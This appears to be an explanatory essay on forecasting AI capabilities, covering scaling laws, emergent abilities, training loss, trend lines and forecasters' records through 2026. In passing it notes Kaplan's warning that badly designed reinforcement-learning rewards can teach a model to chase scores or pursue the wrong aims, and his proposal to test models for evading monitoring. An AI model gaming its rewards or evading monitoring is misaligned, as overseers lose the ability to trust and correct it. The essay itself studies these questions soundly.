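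Unexpected strengths may also stay hidden longer than unexpected weaknesses. Users often come across a model's silly mistakes and post them online, which is how Kelly and colleagues got their starting material. Someone discovers a surprising strength only by asking for something they assume the model can't do. Models already on sale could solve one of Astra's ten open problems, and that ability seems to have stayed hidden for this reason.

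How closely skills are linked also affects how much warning people get. If skills rise together, forecasters can infer much about an untested skill from the tested ones, but dangerous skills would also tend to arrive together, so people might never see one of them on its own. If skills are only loosely linked, a model might learn to break into computers well before it learned to hide the evidence, which would give people time to react to the first skill. That order would be lucky, though, and people couldn't predict it from benchmark scores.

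## Whether training loss tells us which abilities will appear

Forecasters can't learn much from benchmark scores about a skill that no benchmark tests. Pretraining loss looks like a better guide, because a language model acquires many of its abilities while learning to predict text, and the loss measures how well it predicts. Developers can forecast the loss of a very large model before they train it, but they have had much less success predicting what a model with that loss will be able to do.

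### How developers forecast the loss

Training a leading model is expensive, so developers first train small ones and extrapolate. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as a model gets larger, learns from more text or uses more computation in training. The curve is a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in one quantity multiplies the other by the same factor. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind combined model size and data in one formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

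L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens the model learns from. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

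Hoffmann's team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model, the second term is 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34, or about 0.084, and the third is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94.

| Parameters | Tokens | Computation compared with Chinchilla | Loss from the formula |
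|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1/100 | 2.18 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about half as much as the one before. (These figures are for general text, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which are for computer code.)

Such forecasts can work over a very wide range of computation. According to its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI accurately forecast the model's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But the constants in the formula apply only to one training recipe, so a developer can't use them to predict the loss from methods it hasn't invented yet. If researchers find a better way to design the network or choose the text, they have to run the small experiments again.

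### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Versions of GPT-3, for example, could do almost no arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters.

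In one of their cases, the task was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, so a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that larger models wouldn't help. But Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One rule gives no credit unless the answer matches the correct one exactly. When the three researchers instead counted the wrong tokens in each arithmetic answer, GPT-3 models improved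 steadily with size.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right and has the same independent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the task is its chance on a single step raised to the power of 20.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
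| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

A researcher who counted correct steps would see slow, steady improvement from 16 to nearly 20, while one who counted completed tasks would see the model go from almost never completing the task to usually completing it.

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. The weakest model in the table succeeds about once in 87 attempts, so it has a 56% chance of scoring zero on a test of 50 such tasks. On a thousand tasks, it would probably succeed about a dozen times. Schaeffer and his colleagues likewise found that a large enough test showed small models doing better than chance at arithmetic.

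This explains much of the apparent suddenness, but it doesn't show that people can foresee new abilities. People usually care about the whole task. Someone who needs 20 correct steps to break into a bank's computers gets nothing for completing 16, and the bank should worry about the rise in the success rate from 1% to 82% even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

The forecast for each step would also have to be very precise. If a developer expects the next model to get 97% of steps right, it should expect the model to complete about 54% of the tasks. An error of two percentage points either way would change that to 36% or 82%.

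More importantly, someone has to choose the right task to plot before the ability appears. Counting wrong digits in arithmetic was easy once people wanted to know whether language models could add. Nobody can list the steps in a proof that no one has found, or in a kind of attack that no one has thought of.

Some jumps may also be real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve. The pattern remained under scoring rules that gave partial credit. This supports using loss to compare models, but the researchers found those thresholds by testing models that had already crossed them.

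### Predicting test scores before training

Developers usually forecast a benchmark score in two stages. They first predict the loss from the training budget and then predict the score from the loss, or from a related measure such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Errors in the first stage carry over into the second. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the middle stage and fitted scores directly to the budget:

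−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, C is the number of operations used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled the scores so that random guessing would score zero. A score of 40% on a test with four options becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20%.

Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark after 10^21 training operations and 70% after 10^22. If Q is the score, −ln Q has fallen from 0.693 to 0.357, so every tenfold increase in training multiplies it by about 0.515. At 10^23 operations it should be 0.184, which corresponds to a score of 83%. Working backwards gives 26% at 10^20, 7% at 10^19 and less than 1% at 10^18. The same formula covers a period in which the model seems to have no ability, a fast climb and a gradual levelling off.

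The Apple team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much training. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were wrong by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on mathematics word problems. A more flexible curve, with a bend in it, had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points but did better on six of the 12 benchmarks. A forecaster would not have known beforehand which curve would be more accurate on a given benchmark.

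These are good predictions, but they don't cover abilities that haven't appeared yet, which matter most here. When fitting the formula, Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five percentage points above chance, because those results were too noisy. So the method can forecast how fast an ability will grow only after the ability has started to show.

The range is also short by the standards of leading developers. The largest Apple run used about 4 × 10^22 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, but that limit is about 2,500 times the Apple figure. OpenAI extrapolated further for GPT-4, forecasting its average results on a set of programming problems from models that used a thousandth of the computation. Although the average improved smoothly, performance on some individual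 problems got worse as models grew.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined existing data and found that task scores scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could make a predictable trend disappear.

A model can get a multiple-choice question wrong that a smaller model got right, even if it gives the right answer a higher probability. Suppose the smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 25%, so it answers correctly. The larger model has learned more about the subject and gives the right answer 40%, but it has also learned a common misconception and gives the wrong answer 45%, so it answers incorrectly. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

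The two papers are compatible. A developer that keeps its training recipe fixed and picks a benchmark whose scores change predictably with scale can often forecast the score of a somewhat larger model. Lourie and his co-authors give good reason not to assume that an arbitrary new task will be as predictable.

### The abilities that came with each fall in loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki linked several points on the loss scale to abilities that had appeared there.

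| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Models of 2026 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A later model of 2026 | Solutions to major open problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet reached | Unknown |

These small differences in loss compound over a long text, as errors do in a 20-step task. A fall of 0.06, from 0.76 to 0.70, makes each token about 6% more probable on average. Over 100 tokens, the more advanced model assigns the true text a probability about 400 (e^6) times as high. To do that, it presumably has to track many things that the other model misses, such as what a function is for or which mistake a programmer is trying to fix.

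This calculation doesn't show what those things are. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the abilities would appear at those levels of loss. That is consistent with Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted it.

The scale still has some use. Three large falls in loss each brought valuable new abilities, so it is reasonable to expect something valuable from the next one. But Pachocki chose these milestones after seeing the results, and models were improving in other ways over the same period. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore questions how much of the jump in mathematics came from the lower loss. With only a few points on a graph, we can't separate the effect of better pretraining from the effect of better training afterwards.

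Human-level loss isn't a useful reference point either. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse than even fairly small models of the time at guessing the next token of ordinary text. AI was superhuman at this task years before it could match a competent mathematician, so comparing a model's loss with a person's wouldn't show when its other abilities become slightly superhuman.

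Nobody has been able to measure the floor, the lowest possible loss, either. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, loss will fall more slowly but each small improvement will bring a larger leap in intelligence. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60. A model at 0.76 has 0.16 of avoidable loss left, and going to 0.70 removes 38% of it. If the floor is 0.30, the same step removes only 13%. The size of the next gain in ability may therefore depend on where the floor is.

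### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Even the timing of the next step is hard to forecast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data, leaving out an unreleased internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR later gave a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

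The time needed to reach a given loss depends heavily on the assumed rate of decline. Starting from 0.76, a developer whose loss fell by 0.156 a year would reach 0.70 in less than five months and 0.68 in a little over six. At 0.022 a year, reaching those levels would take 2.7 and 3.6 years. OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so it may be partway there.

If AI systems are now making the discoveries that lower the loss, the faster rate could continue or increase. Boaz Barak, who now works at OpenAI, describes a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and the resulting models are better at producing clever ideas. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. But he attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully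 to the design of the most recent models.

A forum user called gw argues for a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026):

1. OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining for two years and failed, so its loss hardly moved.
2. Its researchers, all human, kept finding improvements during those years.
3. Around March 2026 the company solved its problems and released a model that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.
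4. It also had far more computing power than its earlier models had used, so it could train several larger models in quick succession.

gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone shows otherwise. It fits the timing of the break and most of what Pachocki says. It also implies that the slow rate before 2026 was unusually slow. If we ignore the break and measure from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to autumn 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, or about 0.04 a year. At that pace OpenAI would need around 17 months to get from 0.76 to 0.70. The backlog explanation predicts that progress will slow once the company has used up its stored improvements, while the automation explanation predicts that it won't, so the next few models should help to separate them.

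Part of the break might come from how loss is measured. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model's average loss on a 1,000-token passage is 0.90, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer divides the passage into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well overall, the average rises to 900/950, or about 0.95. An uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the later acceleration look larger. It could not by itself produce a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

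Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact for another reason. OpenAI measures loss on code, and developers have increasingly focused on code in training, so the recent fall might exaggerate general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov tested 19 openly available models on new code, web pages and miscellaneous text. Models that were better at predicting one of these were generally better at predicting the others, which is some evidence against Ord's explanation. But none of the models came from OpenAI, and OpenAI admits that its own test set is small.

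Data from other companies would help more. Microsoft has reported a figure of 0.819 for one of its base models, which is comparable with OpenAI's figures because Microsoft used the same test set and tokenizer, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That difference somewhat supports gw's view that OpenAI was catching up after a stall.

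### Models with the same loss and very different abilities

OpenAI's flat years are also the best evidence that training loss misses much of what a model can do. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. But anyone who had used both would have noticed a huge difference in their abilities. Most of that progress came after pretraining, when developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and taught models to reason at length before replying.

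Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point in his reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development. IT之家 reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

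| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores were 22 points apart. If Anthropic's scores match Epoch's scale, that gap is the difference between about 2% and 68% on the ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but the third-highest score. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

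A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong aims. Once a measure becomes a target, people find ways to satisfy it without serving its purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. However capable the model was, its measured loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because it would give that text zero probability.

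Ivanov also estimated how much a model's loss leaves out, using the 19 open models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula using only loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their Epoch scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. So loss and release date together are quite informative about overall ability, at least for these models. The leading companies' closed models might behave differently, and an overall score still wouldn't identify the particular abilities a new model will have.

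These gains outside pretraining may also explain why the main capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. A company can raise its benchmark scores by improving either that skill or the base model. OpenAI may have relied mainly on improving the skill while its loss was flat, and more on improving the base model in 2026, so its total progress could have been steadier than its progress on either part. If the researchers' hypothesis is right, a forecaster would have to predict both parts, and no scaling law for the effects of reinforcement learning is as well established as the one for pretraining.

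Kaplan would rather combine several safeguards than rely on one threshold. He proposes measuring capability after all training is complete, testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, placing outside auditors inside companies, and waiting before a company uses a new model to develop the next. The first two require a finished model, so they could reveal a dangerous ability before the company put the model to work, but not before it built the model.

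## How well trends and forecasters have predicted AI progress

People can try to predict what a future AI model will be able to do by extending trends from earlier models or by asking forecasters. Both methods now have a track record, though mostly for predicting benchmark scores.

### Trying out trend lines on later data

With enough adjustable numbers, a curve can fit almost any set of past results, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will predict next year's. In April 2026 Epoch AI instead tested eight kinds of curve on results that it had left out when fitting them:

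1. Take a measure of AI ability and keep only the results up to an early date, such as June 2024.
2. Fit each curve to those results. The simplest curve was a straight line, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.
3. Compare each curve's predictions for the next six months with what happened.
4. Add the next result to the early data and repeat.

Epoch summarised the errors by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If a curve predicts scores of 150 and 152 but the models score 151 and 155, the errors are 1 and 3, and the result is √((1 + 9) / 2), or about 2.2.

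Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines predicted these three measures best, one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models began above the line for other models and then improved two to three times as fast.

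The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and developers had not been training them for such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

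A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the two lines, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models only that September. Epoch's result shows how well someone could have predicted progress after seeing a few reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so the data do not settle how fast progress is speeding up. The forecasts from these curves can differ enormously over five years even if they are similar over the next six months.

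### What the old line would have missed

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated its two trend lines for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score had risen by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year since. Extended to mid-November 2026, the pre-reasoning trend gives a score of about 146 and the later trend gives 168. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month.

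The old trend line would have predicted 146, about 28 points too low. OpenAI's o3 had already passed 146 in April 2025, so the old line was about 19 months behind, and it would not have reached 174 until 2031. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, the old line implied an expected score of a little over half, while a model at 174 should solve almost all of them.

The arrival of reasoning models immediately raised the best score by about 5 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to ten years of progress or more, so this one would have been far too small to count. The steeper trend then added about 17 points over two years, and Fable 5.2 scored another 6 points above the new trend line. Most of the error therefore came from faster progress that continued after the jump, much as Grace found with superconductors.

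The new line did slightly better. Epoch's 90% range for a record-setting model in mid-November ran from about 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. If the line is right, a score that high should occur about one time in 20. The result could have been luck or an early sign that progress was speeding up again.

### Why time horizons have become so uncertain

Time horizons, in hours and minutes, are easier to picture than index scores. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how METR measures them. METR pays programmers to carry out tasks and times them. The easiest take a few seconds and the hardest about 30 hours. METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits the usual S-shaped curve:

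chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. Suppose h is four hours and β is 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is σ(1.2), or 77%. On a 16-hour task it is 23%. The same agent's 80% horizon is about 48 minutes, so the horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen.

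The length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and three hours for GPT-5. By April 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The interval was so wide because Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. To estimate a horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails as well as plenty that it completes. If METR had just five tasks of 30 hours each, then with the same β as before, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete exactly two of them 32% of the time. An agent with a 5-hour horizon would also do so 17% of the time, as would one with a 66-hour horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20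 hours.

The uncertainty makes it hard to tell how fast horizons are growing. METR originally found that they doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold in a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5, which had a horizon of three hours. The old pace would give Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5.4 hours, and the new one 9.5. Both are inside METR's interval, so the result could not show which pace was right. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets, because developers could no longer increase it so quickly.

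Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to do it. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the abilities needed for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Even an exact time horizon would describe only neatly defined tasks, and Naam finds that extrapolating from it overstates what agents do in real research.

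### The forecasters of 2022

Forecasters can account for things a trend line leaves out, such as a new training method or a surge of investment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI and other possible dangers, and spent months trying to persuade one another. The tournament ended in October, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

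Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks MATH (contest problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In a September 2025 paper, the institute calculated how much probability each group had given to the actual results.

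| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The typical superforecaster expected olympiad gold in about 2035 and the typical expert in about 2030. An AI system managed it in July 2025.

These are bad results, but the four failures are related. Anyone who underestimated how much money and computing power would go into language models would probably have missed all four. The experts did somewhat better than the superforecasters, whose usual strength is judging how often similar things have happened before. That skill was less useful for a technology with such a short recent history.

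### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano's only bet was on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In late 2021 they discussed whether an AI system built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of more than 16%, and Christiano, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, gave it less than 8%. An existing public challenge required developers to release the system's code before the contest, but Yudkowsky dropped that condition because it had nothing to do with ability.

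OpenAI's gold-medal score in July 2025 won Yudkowsky the bet. Assuming he gave gold a chance of exactly 16% and Christiano exactly 8%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance of being right. If no system had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or 1.1 to 1, and his chance would have risen from 50% to 52%.

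Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano thought gold was likely. Yudkowsky's 16% was about seven times the superforecasters' 2.3%, a larger advantage than he had over Christiano.

The bet also wasn't a direct test of whether AI advances in jumps. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points at the 2024 olympiad, one short of gold, so the medal followed a near miss. Christiano expects progress to look like that, although he thought gold would take longer. He had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, which under his terms was usually problem 6. All the models failed problem 6 in 2025. DeepMind had solved problem 6 in 2024, but under Christiano's rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3, and DeepMind didn't solve that one.

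### One year ahead, in 2025

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to predict several measures for the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Before | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
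| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but many respondents answered after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks the 138 people who answered before the announcement separately from the 275 who answered after it. Most respondents therefore had to predict a rise of about 16 points rather than 38.

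On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong solution by human experts. Some people predicted an average score above 1.82, the highest METR thinks possible, apparently without checking that limit. The official result is also slightly unreliable because it comes from a Google model that had attempted only five of the seven problems.

The Cybench forecast was too low, partly because respondents reasoned that the benchmark was hard and did not extend the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, which might suggest that their models could help hackers. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. Respondents had good reasons to expect a score near 90%, including how hard developers train for this benchmark, but the best score reached only about 81%. Epoch found no clear explanation for the error and thought it might be due to chance.

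The revenue forecast was the furthest off. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024, and the true figure for December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The forecast would still have been too low with the correct starting figure, since tripling that gives only $19.2 billion.

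Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The respondents' average Brier score was (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge their forecasting skill. On weapons, though, they had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

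These respondents were unusually interested in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group was about right on benchmarks, but respondents who expected such machines later than 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as the others. Accurate predictions of next year's scores therefore don't show that a forecaster is right about what those scores will lead to, although the AI Futures Project notes that a naive reader might conclude from the group's accuracy that AI is on course for 2030.

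### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her predictions for the end of 2026 in Planned Obsolescence. The top ECI score at the time was 154, and she expected it to reach 169. Fable 5.2 scored 174 seven weeks before the end of 2026.

Epoch has changed the index since then, which could have inflated the result, but the effect on this comparison seems small. According to Aigazine, the index has used each model's best result across all settings since March 2026. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists the Google model at 153, compared with 154 in Cotra's listing, and the highest score so far at 173, one point below the figure Epoch announced in November. By those scores, the record rose by 20 points, compared with the 15 Cotra had expected.

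Cotra also expected about 80% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87% for a model Anthropic released in June. This comparison is less direct because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of the full benchmark's problems, which raised scores, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

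Her other numerical forecasts are still open or hard to check. She expected the longest time horizon to reach 24 hours but warned that METR would need new tasks to measure even that. She expected the three companies' combined annualized revenue to reach $110 billion, with a one in five chance that it would exceed $300 billion. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue was growing eightfold per year early in 2026. If that growth had lasted all year, the total would be about $240 billion.

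Cotra's predictions about particular abilities are more revealing. She listed five things that AI systems probably still could not do by the end of 2026, and was about 80% confident of each:

- play a complicated new video game as well as a top player
- organise a wedding for 100 guests
- make a short film that could pass for a festival entry
- write a text adventure game with ten hours of excellent play
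- write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science

OpenAI's October release of mathematical results showed that she was wrong about the paper. One error in five is what 80% confidence implies, so her calibration may turn out to be excellent. Her ECI forecast was only five points too low, but it gave little hint of one of the year's most important new abilities, which she didn't expect.

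The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

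A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, but the result was weaker evidence of a five-year error than it first appeared.

The panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem met that description in September 2026, and so did the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Mowshowitz credits jointly to Claude and Alpöge. The experts were right that it would probably happen, but their forecast implies only about a 6% chance in any one year, assuming the chance stayed the same each year until it happened.

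### How much faster Anthropic is moving

If progress is speeding up inside AI companies, forecasts based on released models will lag behind. In autumn 2026 METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 people. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

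The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its recent models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models.

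The estimated speed-up also depends on when the change is assumed to have begun. When Anthropic released the first figures for its Mythos Preview model in April, growth had sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.3 if it began with Claude Opus 4.6, about two months later. In a short series, a single very strong model at the end can make the slope look almost arbitrarily steep.

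That raises the possibility of a jump followed by ordinary progress. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could read the data this way, with one step up at Mythos, but says the internal models rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year. If the earlier pace was about 15.5 points, dprkay's line rises by about 25. The two would differ by only four points after a year, and under either one, a forecast based on the old pace would be far too slow.

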